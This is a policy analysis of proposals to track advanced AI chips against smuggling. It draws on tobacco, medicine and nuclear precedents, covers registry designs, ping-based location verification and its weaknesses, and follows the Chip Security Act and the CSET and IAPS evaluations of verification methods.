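Each national government appoints a body to issue the codes. The manufacturer prints them on the packs and links the packs to cartons, cases and pallets. Every company that then handles the tobacco, up to the last one before the shop, reports its arrival and departure, and a central database collects the reports. A customs officer who seizes a genuine pack can look up where the manufacturer meant it to go and which company last reported having it. The European medicine system does not record most of these movements.

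Neither the shopkeeper nor the smoker has to scan anything, so the record stops one step before the sale. The record also can't show the route of cigarettes made in illegal factories. The auditors report that authorities have found such factories in almost every member state. A typical one runs for two to four months and recovers its set-up costs within weeks. In 2025, Belgian authorities closed one that had four production lines and ran day and night. EU law does not require anyone to track the raw tobacco and machines that these factories need.

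A register of legal production would cover much more of the illicit trade in chips than it does in cigarettes, because smugglers can't make H100s in illegal factories. The closest substitute for buying smuggled chips is renting chips.

### When the industry runs the system

A cigarette manufacturer earns the same from a genuine pack whether or not a smuggler later avoids the tax on it, so it has little reason to expose its own distributors. Philip Morris nevertheless designed an early numbering system, Codentify, and licensed it to its largest competitors. Equipment on the companies' own production lines generated the codes. Public health groups objected that governments would rely on the industry to report its own output honestly. The Protocol now forbids governments from delegating their tracking duties to tobacco companies.

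The EU's system is a compromise between government and industry control. Governments appoint the bodies that issue the codes, but manufacturers arrange and pay for the first level of data storage, using outside companies that the Commission must approve. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) concludes that EU tobacco law meets the Protocol's requirements. According to Ward's *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, the International Tax Stamp, Authentication and Traceability Association (ITSA) disagrees and wants governments to control all the critical parts. ITSA's members would benefit from a switch to physical tax stamps, but health groups that don't sell stamps, such as Smoke Free Partnership, also want a system fully independent of the industry.

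The auditors were more worried about separate agreements between governments and manufacturers. In 2010 the Commission and nearly all member states signed agreements with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco. The companies agreed to share information and make payments, including some when authorities seize genuine products. The EU's anti-fraud office has never issued either company a notice of non-compliance, and nobody has assessed what the agreements achieved.

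About half the member states also have their own voluntary agreements with manufacturers. Customs officials in the four countries the auditors visited did not know what their governments' agreements contained, but they valued the companies' help in identifying machinery and telling fake cigarettes from genuine ones. The auditors worried that enforcement might drift towards the problems manufacturers care about most, such as counterfeits, which take sales from them.

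Drug companies have a better reason to cooperate, because fake medicines cost them sales and damage their reputation. They run Europe's medicine databases with wholesalers and pharmacists, under the supervision of national regulators. Even so, the Commission found that conflicts over how to use the data had delayed decisions. Investigators also can't immediately trace a pack's history across borders, although the rules say they should be able to.

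Nvidia's position is closer to that of a cigarette manufacturer, because Nvidia earns the same from a chip that stays in Malaysia as from one that a smuggler takes to China, although a scandal could bring penalties or tighter export rules. Nvidia would still have to do much of the technical work, because it makes the keys and has the sales records. BIS should therefore receive the original data directly, and test the system by reporting a few chips missing to see whether anyone notices.

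### Measured effects on the illicit trade

The evidence that cigarette tracking has reduced smuggling is weak. Ward quotes the Commission's evaluation as finding "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade". The Commission infers that tracking probably helped an existing decline continue. That is possible, but the evaluation would have found the same slope if tracking had made no difference.

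Other figures show an increase. The consultancy KPMG estimates that Europeans smoked 41.8 billion illicit cigarettes in 2025, or 10.3% of all cigarettes in the EU, according to EU Reporter (2026). Its estimate a year earlier was 38.9 billion. Philip Morris commissioned the study, and the auditors advise caution with it. They cite an estimate of 8.8% for 2023 but found no reliable, independent figure for the size of the illicit market, which makes it very hard to measure the effect of any policy.

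The mix of illicit products is more encouraging. The auditors observed that seizures had gradually shifted from genuine products toward counterfeits. KPMG puts counterfeits at 44% of illicit consumption, and some had working QR codes. Tracking may have made genuine packs riskier to smuggle, and criminals may have responded by making their own. But the growth of illegal factories could also explain the change on its own.

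Officials also need to share what they find. The auditors examined ten seizures in each of four countries and found cooperation with another member state in only 14 of the 40 cases. Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments* lists stronger tracking among the Commission's priorities for revising the law, but a better database won't help much if customs officers don't tell the next country what they seized. BIS would have the same problem with a chip that passed through Malaysia, Vietnam and Hong Kong.

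### When buyer and seller both stay silent

A $30 check would add 0.1% to the price of a $30,000 GPU but would cost more than many packs of pills. BIS could therefore require a report at every sale and at regular intervals afterwards without adding much to the cost of a GPU.

More money would not solve the problem of who would scan the chips when they are sold. Europe's medicine system relies on pharmacists to scan packs, and they can lose their licences and generally want their patients to get genuine medicine. The last seller of a smuggled GPU has no such motive. The buyer in China knows the GPU is smuggled and needs the seller to keep quiet, so neither would record the sale in an American database.

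A chip register would therefore have to treat a missing report as a warning, which works only if nearly all honest owners report on time. In Europe's medicine system, pharmacists and other users still fail to check out about one pack in ten, or roughly a billion packs a year, which is far too many to investigate. If the owners of five million chips missed reports at the same rate, BIS would have 500,000 chips to investigate.

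Tying payments to reports could give owners a reason to file them. Four of the national regulators that answered the Commission's survey said their countries also used the medicine databases for reimbursement. If a health insurer pays only for packs that a pharmacy has checked out, the pharmacy loses money whenever it skips a scan.

A comparable rule for chips might require a deposit that the buyer would get back in instalments as long as each GPU kept reporting from an approved place. At $3,000 a chip, a smuggler who diverted 10,000 GPUs would lose up to $30 million. But honest companies would have to tie up the same amount for several years, and a smuggler could pass the loss on if Chinese buyers would pay 10% more.

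## How the precedents entered proposals for AI chips, 2022 to 2025

Researchers began looking for tracking systems to copy in 2022, the year the United States first restricted advanced chips as a class. Many were less concerned with smuggling than with AI itself, and wanted governments to be able to limit dangerous AI development or check that a rival was keeping a promise to limit it. They expected that either would first require a list of the chips. This helps explain why they borrowed more from nuclear inspectors than from customs officers or pharmacists.

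O'Keefe (2022), in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, asked other researchers for examples of "stock and flow accounting". Under such a regime, anyone holding a regulated chip would have to declare it by its unique number, in real time, and would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. O'Keefe already had nuclear material, firearms, cars, real estate and some financial instruments in mind. An ideal comparison would have many of these traits:

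- The tracked thing is a physical object.
- It is economically important.
- It has both civilian and military uses.
- Owners must register what they hold and every transfer.
- Owners who fail to register face penalties.

O'Keefe noted that many of the examples lacked some of the traits. American guns lack the fourth, because most private resales go unrecorded. Readers suggested controlled drugs, aircraft, ships' hulls, ingredients for explosives, and luxury clothing that makers track to expose counterfeits. Radioactive sources would have been a better match than most of these.

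The list leaves out whether the holder wants the system to work, which has mattered a great deal in practice. Cars have most of the traits, but car registration also works because police can stop a car that has no number plates. Police can't spot unregistered GPUs in the same way.

### Shavit's directory of chip owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic design of the chip register. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The design was meant to let inspectors check whether a developer had broken a rule on training large models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records that explained the snapshots. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the records.

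A developer could defeat this scheme by training on chips that the inspectors did not know about. Shavit therefore proposed a directory listing the owner of every advanced AI chip. Owners would update it whenever a chip was sold or damaged, and the last recorded owner would have to present the chip on request. Shavit thought an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could do the work.

The directory also covers resales, whereas American gun records stop at the first retail sale. If an owner sold a chip secretly, the directory would still name that owner, who would have to explain the chip's absence at the next inspection. Owners therefore have a reason to record sales, unless they are shell companies that will be gone by then.

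### Baker's layers of detection

Baker's study of nuclear arms control, published the same year, has an appendix with a much fuller design. Baker includes it to show that older methods could cover chips, not as a policy recommendation. Under a hypothetical treaty, member governments would report to an international organisation the identifier, specifications and location of every advanced AI chip, and of the machines that make them. They would keep data-centre chips in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for limited periods in transit.

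Baker then considers how a government might cheat, and takes most of the checks against cheating from nuclear treaties. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, watched the gates of a missile factory around the clock, and Baker suggests doing the same at chip factories.

| How a government might get unlisted chips | How inspectors might notice |
|---|---|
| Understate a factory's output | Meters on the chip-making machines, records of materials bought, a permanent watch at the gates |
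| Run undeclared machines in a declared factory | Inspections, comparison of the building with its drawings, purchase records, the watch at the gates |
| Build a secret factory | Satellite pictures, suppliers' sales records, visits to suspect sites |
| Remove chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of listed chips, video cameras |
| Divert chips in transit | Cameras during the journey, random checks at the destination |
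| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction site |

If unlisted chips got past these checks, inspectors might still find them in use. They could use satellites to look for secret data centres, or track purchases of the equipment a data centre needs. A government might also hide the chips among lawful ones at a declared site, so inspectors would count the chips in server rooms and check rooms that supposedly had none. Informants might also reveal chips that the other methods had missed.

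Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large secret stock of chips. At least two could expose how a government got the chips, at least two could expose where it kept them, and informants are the fifth. If the layers were independent and each had an even chance of succeeding, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. In practice they would not be independent, because a government that controlled the managers of a chip factory could have them falsify the output figures, drawings and purchase records together.

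To address the excuse that a missing chip is in transit, Baker also suggests making each site keep its chips for a minimum time between receiving them and sending them on. An inspector who arrived during that time would know that the chip should be there. Governments could require old chips to be stored before they are destroyed, for long enough that a chip diverted at the end would be obsolete.

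All of this depends on the government letting inspectors in, chips having identifiers that are hard to remove, and advanced AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. Baker also assumed that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips running for a year, partly because Google had trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. On that basis, inspecting the world's large data centres (somewhere between 100 and 1,000 of them) looked manageable compared with the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA did each year.

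Those figures are now out of date, and export controls need to detect smaller losses than Baker's treaty would. BIS's threshold for remote access is about 760 H100s, and detecting a loss of that size would take about 13 times as many random checks as detecting a loss of 10,000 chips.

### Two registry proposals of 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposed an international registry of new AI chips bound for large computing centres. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use the ledger to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. The paper borrows from gun control in discussing "ghost chips", unnumbered chips from a factory that hides some of its output. It considers them unlikely because advanced chips are too hard to make for anyone to set up a secret factory anywhere near the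 state of the art.

At the time, Sastry and colleagues saw the cheapest way to give each chip a unique identifier as an open question. One of their ideas was to use the tiny random differences between chips as a fingerprint, much as the ultrasonic tag of the 1990s used irregularities in a missile's casing. The built-in keys have largely settled the question for recent Nvidia GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues were more worried about misuse of the registry. A corrupt or oppressive government could learn a lot from a list of who owns how much computing power. But a duty to report large transactions has a precedent, since American businesses already have to tell the tax authorities about any cash payment of more than $10,000. Sastry and colleagues suggested covering only the kinds or quantities of chips that private individuals rarely buy.

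Later in 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* examined how the United States could set up a registry by itself. Its precedents came from American law. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, weapons manufacturers must register with the government, and exporters need approval to transfer weapons. Registering AI chips at the factory looked easy by comparison, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and officials would have to deal with only two or three companies.

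Resales abroad looked much harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for requiring foreign companies to report sales between themselves. The closest legal tool was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS could threaten to cut off companies that did not report, but it would need a far wider version of the rule, and allied governments would probably object. BIS also could not enforce a registry without more funding from Congress.

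This analysis still describes the legal difficulty well, but some of its forecasts have held up poorly. It predicted that any registry would come from the executive branch because Congress was deadlocked. It also called a government requirement for location features in chips unlikely, and described such features as hard to build and easy to bypass. A year later, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which is about these features.

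### Who answers for a missing chip

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds a chain of custody to the registry. The paper, which dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, countries that make AI chips would sell large quantities only to countries that accepted international safeguards on AI.

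The agreement would start with a registry, which Belfield suggests could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each later holder would then be added to the chain of custody, and the latest holder would be responsible if a chip disappeared. Auditors would visit factories, sellers and data centres at random and check a sample of the chips.

Six companies would be enough to measure how many chips the world was making and how many the biggest buyers had, but not to stop smuggling. The six do not include Supermicro, Dell, or the distributors and small cloud companies that handle chips after them, and the known diversions happened in that part of the chain. Belfield also wrote that most assessments considered diversion small and insignificant. That view is now outdated, because Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips were smuggled in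 2024 and 2025.

The rule about the latest holder gives every company a reason to check its customer, but it needs exceptions. A data centre that has been burgled should not face the same penalty as one that sold its chips to a smuggler. But if a police report is enough to escape liability, smugglers will report false burglaries. A regulator could excuse a first loss, then look more closely at any owner who has a second.

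In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered a harder case, in which the United States and China had a treaty and either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They judged that a registry of chip owners and locations was feasible within a year, given the political will. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras. Governments could also move the chips into a small number of buildings, without changing who owned them, so that inspectors had fewer places to watch.

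They preferred to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of them house AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. They thought a hidden site might still become detectable if it held more than 50,000 AI chips.

The April 2025 proposal *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would register more than chips. Its list includes data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories, with random inspections for each. It also applies random checks to the making of the chips, in case someone sabotages their security features. Testers would take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

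1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The maker would also give each customer a random assortment of devices, so a saboteur could not arrange to buy the altered ones. According to the same proposal, a registry might eventually become unnecessary if chips could block every forbidden use themselves and nobody could tamper with them, but the first such chips will probably not be that good.

### The life of a registry entry

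These proposals describe parts of a registry, but none follows a single chip through all of them. The table does this for an imaginary GPU that a cloud company in Malaysia buys and later resells to a company in Japan.

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry then shows | What auditors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry finishes a batch of chips | Foundry | How many chips it made and how many failed testing | Output logs and purchases of materials |
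| The packaging company completes the GPU | Packaging company and Nvidia | A new entry with the serial number and a code for checking the GPU's key; Nvidia is the holder | The number of chips that the foundry sent |
| A server maker installs the GPU | Nvidia and the server maker | The server maker is the holder; the entry also gives the server's number | Shipping papers |
| The Malaysian company buys the server | Server maker and buyer | The Malaysian company is the holder, with an address in Johor | Customs records, location checks, random visits |
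| Three years later, the GPU goes to Japan | Seller and buyer | The Japanese company becomes the holder after it has checked the GPU's key | Export and import records, a new location check |
| The GPU fails | Japanese company | The GPU is out of service, and the company is still responsible for it | A visit to see the dead GPU |
| A disposal company shreds it | Disposal company, with a witness | The entry is closed but not deleted | The owner's report of the failure |

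A registry entry is useful mainly because several parties contribute to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors cross-check entries against factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large computing companies. A smuggler would then need consistent false documents from several organisations. The paper suggests that the body in charge could work like the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, but these are weak models because governments use them to coordinate export rules, and neither sends out inspectors.

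The resale to Japan is the riskiest step. If nobody in Japan confirms the sale, the Malaysian company remains responsible. If the Malaysian company reports nothing, officials will learn of the sale only when an inspector asks for the GPU or a location check fails.

Reports of failed or scrapped chips need nearly as much care, because an owner could report a working GPU as dead and sell it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The registry should also keep a chip's entry after closing it. If a chip recorded as destroyed later answered a query, officials would know which disposal company to investigate.

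### Timing a chip's reply

In a 2024 IAPS report on location verification, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to check remotely whether a chip is at its recorded location. They first considered more familiar methods. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but it works poorly indoors, and researchers have faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. Methods based on internet addresses are also easy to fool. The method they proposed uses the timing of signals, which is much less precise but harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

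A trusted server at a known location, which Brass and Aarne call a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends the result back. The landmark can check that the signature came from that key without knowing the key itself. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

The landmark also measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the distance can be at most half the round-trip time multiplied by that speed:

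distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond the chip is within 500 kilometres of the landmark. The round trip over fibre between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds, so a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is not in Hong Kong.

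Brass and Aarne tried the method on real network measurements, using a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts its source within 933 kilometres of Osaka, a circle that includes no part of China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts its source within 4,848 kilometres. That circle includes much of China but also Tokyo, so the slow reply is only a reason to ask the owner about the chip.

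### Why a slow reply proves little

Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, because no signal can travel faster than light. Cables do not run straight, and internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. Brass and Aarne traced one message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The chip's owner can also add delay on purpose.

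This suits export controls, because an owner only has to prove that a chip is outside China, and delaying the reply only loses that proof. Brass and Aarne therefore suggest a fixed time limit for replies to each landmark, with further questions about any chip that misses it. They estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world.

The response-time limit has to be very short near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only for chips that answered within about 1.4 milliseconds. A chip in Hanoi should manage this over a good connection, but one elsewhere in Vietnam might need another landmark nearby.

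Signals can also travel faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond. Radio and laser signals through the air travel at about 300, so a reply in 5 milliseconds could in principle come from 750 kilometres away. A verifier could assume the higher speed to be safe, but Brass and Aarne's trials suggested that chips that were where their owners said would then fail often, perhaps more than half the time. Some verifiers might instead assume typical internet delays to get a smaller circle. They would lose the physical guarantee, because a fast private line could then make a chip look closer than it was.

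### Relays, stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler could put a computer near the landmark to relay each challenge to a chip in China and return the chip's answer. As long as the key stays inside the chip, the signal still has to travel to China and back, so the answer arrives too late to pass the timing check.

A stolen key would defeat this method. Someone who extracted the key could copy it to a computer near the landmark, and that computer could sign the challenge and reply in time while the chip was thousands of kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the H100's key was safe from the most capable governments. In late 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two more years, or perhaps somewhat less if engineers added a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips.

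The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who took one over could make it report false times. Brass and Aarne therefore warn against relying on landmarks inside China.

None of this helps with a chip that is switched off, such as a GPU stored in a warehouse. The landmark gets no response, just as it would if the chip had failed, were on a ship, or belonged to someone who had blocked the connection. If nobody follows up on chips that don't respond, a smuggler doesn't need to steal a key. The registry would have to state how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must explain, and whether the chip is supposed to be in storage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that chips could log when they were on and off, and inspectors could compare the log with the owner's explanation.

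IAPS cites mobile phones as a precedent. Every phone has its own number, and when it joins a network, the operator can compare the number with a list of stolen phones and refuse service. The user of a stolen phone has to reveal its number because the phone is of little use without a network. The precedent is less encouraging for AI chips, because a GPU in Shanghai can train a model without contacting anyone outside the building.

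The method's value therefore depends on who is trying to evade it. Brass and Aarne expected it to work well against companies that fear discovery, and reasonably well against shell companies, which would struggle to maintain false locations for thousands of chips. They did not expect it to stop a government that didn't mind getting caught. They concluded that an imperfect check was still worth having soon. This seems reasonable for smuggling through third countries, where a chip that stopped responding would at least give investigators a company to visit, but it would be too optimistic for a treaty between great powers.

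### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, argued in 2023 that AI differed from nuclear weapons in the way that mattered most for arms control. Governments could count nuclear weapons and the plants that make them because they are physical objects. But "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual", they wrote, and it develops in people's minds and in laboratories, where outsiders can hardly observe it.

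Advocates of chip tracking reply that AI also needs a great deal of hardware. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, but the chips that produced it are physical objects that can be counted. Belfield adds that AI chips come from fewer sources than nuclear equipment does. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

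This answers the claim that there is nothing to count, but it leaves open how much the count reveals. Better software does little to reduce the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls as developers find more efficient methods. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* responds that these methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest computing centres should keep producing the most capable models. If so, a registry could help governments watch the leading developers, but it could not permanently keep any particular ability out of reach. Belfield concedes that the comparison would be much weaker if developers stopped needing ever larger concentrations of chips.

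Baker lists other differences that weaken the analogy. Nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer is doing. Governments also negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, while many of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023. Baker concludes that chip inspections could become about as difficult as nuclear ones, but only after years of preparation, including developing ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's secrets.

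Researchers have continued to use the comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows chips from fabrication until they are destroyed with nuclear material accountancy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers what happens if a developer splits a training run over many small sites. Split training is less efficient and needs more chips, so a registry that covered most of the world's stock would be hard to evade by splitting. But newer techniques let developers combine different kinds of hardware, so someone could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a limit without the regulator knowing.

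The nuclear comparison seems sound for counting chips, but it is much less helpful in explaining why a country would agree to the count. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, and Belfield expects the same complaint about a chip agreement. The reply is that American controls already shut China out, so an agreement would at least offer it a way back in. Since then, the January 2026 licensing policy has let some chips into China on certain conditions. But the United States sets those conditions alone and can change them, so China has not had to accept international inspectors in return.

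## Attempts to require chip tracking, 2025 to December 2026

BIS's diffusion framework, published in January 2025, was the first American rule to tie sales of AI chips to where the buyer kept them. It lasted four months. The framework let trusted data-centre companies, known as validated end users, import chips without a separate licence for each order. A company from the United States or a close ally could get the broadest approval only if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country, such as Malaysia.

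To enforce such a limit, BIS would have needed to know where a company's chips were, and it would have relied heavily on the companies' own reports. This was never tested, because on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Officials complained that the framework created red tape and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier, so the decision was not a rejection of tracking.

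In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reported in August that a tracking requirement was under consideration. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*, early discussions centred on estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to reply, because satellite positioning is impractical in data centres.

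### Trackers hidden in shipments

Investigators were already tracking some shipments without a new rule. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, including Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. According to Reuters, agents hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers. American export investigators had used this method for decades, for example on aircraft equipment in 1985.

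A hidden tracker can lead agents to an undeclared warehouse while the goods are still moving, but agents must already suspect the shipment. Smugglers also know about the method, and Reuters quoted a court filing in which one suspect told another to check servers carefully for trackers. If the tracker is in the packaging, a smuggler can unpack the server and leave the tracker behind, which is the same weakness as that of Fetter and Garwin's tag on a tank's fender.

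### China's questions for Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in its H20 chip. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said that the US government would let it resume selling the chip to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

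Software can locate a chip without giving anyone the power to shut it down. A timing check, for example, shows only roughly how far away the chip is. But a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer may doubt that the software only measures distance.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August with a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He compared built-in kill switches to the Clipper chip of 1993, which the National Security Agency designed to encrypt phone calls while the government kept spare keys. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and the government soon gave up on it. Reber also rejected the comparison between kill switches and features for finding a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use those features.

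The Clipper chip is a good warning against kill switches and spare keys. It is less relevant to timing checks, because the secret key stays inside the GPU and the server doesn't need a copy.

China has continued to object. In July 2026 it denounced three chip measures that Congress was considering, including the tracking bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Its objections may be one reason China has been slow to approve imports of the Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, though nobody has shown this.

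### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The original version would have required the most capable AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). By then the bill had become more flexible and less strict.

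| Provision | Original bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Acceptable checks | Location verification in the product | Audits, certifications, pings or another method that the Commerce Department approves |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
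| Changes to hardware | Not ruled out | The Act does not direct the department to require any |

The amendment covers data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them. It excludes gaming graphics cards, ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip in the United States. Foundries have no duties unless they also design the chips. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore cover a GPU already running in Malaysia if the owner sold it, but apparently not if the owner kept it. The Commerce Department could still check that GPU under a separate power to verify the ownership and location of exported chips.

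The department would choose among four kinds of check and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another company that the department considers reliable
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server
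- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

An American company can certify its own chips only if it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this for a data centre it runs in Malaysia, but a distributor that sells servers and hands them over could not. This division seems sensible, since the known diversions mostly involved companies that the original seller didn't control. But certification still relies on the company's word, as does the yearly confirmation from owners of radioactive sources.

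Owners can also evade audits by moving incriminating equipment away if they know when inspectors are coming. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the committee's version asks for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by choosing sites at random or giving very short notice. The department could still require surprise visits in the final rule, since nothing in the bill prevents it.

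The reporting provision has more potential. The department may require a company to report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the forbidden countries, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The company would then have to explain why a chip had stopped responding, much as a nuclear plant has to explain missing plutonium. The 2025 text would have required exporters to report only when they had credible evidence of wrongdoing, which they could avoid getting by not looking for it. But that duty would have been compulsory, while the newer one exists only if the department decides to include it.

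The amendment also allows the department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The department could demand the information for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. These powers would provide a legal basis for much of the registry that researchers had been proposing since 2022, but again the department may decide not to create it.

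Officials who did not want strict checks would have other ways to weaken them. The committee's version required chips to have reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's text requires them only as far as the Commerce Department's recommendations support them, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending less. The department could also waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and enough untracked foreign chips were available. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before doing so.

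### CSET's comparison of five methods

If the bill passes, BIS will have to decide which methods are good enough. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

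Feldgoise told Tavenner that the CSET researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, a company can enter false data in inventory software. The researchers recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria.

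They then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, probably largely because each additional inspection requires another trip, while a server can ping a chip again at almost no cost. Monthly pings would also expose a missing chip much sooner than a yearly visit would.

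If a result holds in every scenario, that is strong evidence that it does not depend on one doubtful cost estimate. However, running a model millions of times cannot correct for anything it leaves out. If smugglers learned to copy GPU keys cheaply, for instance, pings would become less valuable, and inspections might compare better. Feldgoise also says nobody can know how much smuggling either method would deter.

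Pings are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's finding that they can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, and a round trip that short requires a server very close to the chip. This accuracy is enough to show that a GPU in Johor is not in China, but not that someone has moved it to another data centre nearby, where a different company might be using it.

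The CSET researchers therefore see inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up a suspicious result.

### IAPS's methods and BIS's staff

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS guide that Bruna Avellar co-wrote, covers ways to check who is using a chip and for what purpose, as well as where it is. All the methods could be in use within about a year, which is also how long Huizenga's amendment gives the Commerce Department.

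| Method | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Location | Expensive, so best kept for high-risk exports |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Location | The owner may stage it or fake the video with AI |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | Reveals little while the chip is in transit or storage |
| Searching company records for hidden owners | User | Works before the sale but does not monitor the buyer afterwards |
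| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's known business | Use | Does not show what the chips are running |

Avellar suggests starting with timing checks and having an auditor inspect, by video or in person, when something looks wrong. CSET's researchers would not accept video alone because it is not secure enough. The disagreement matters less if BIS uses video tours only to decide where to send inspectors. If BIS closed cases based on video alone, a smuggler could avoid an in-person inspection with a convincing fake.

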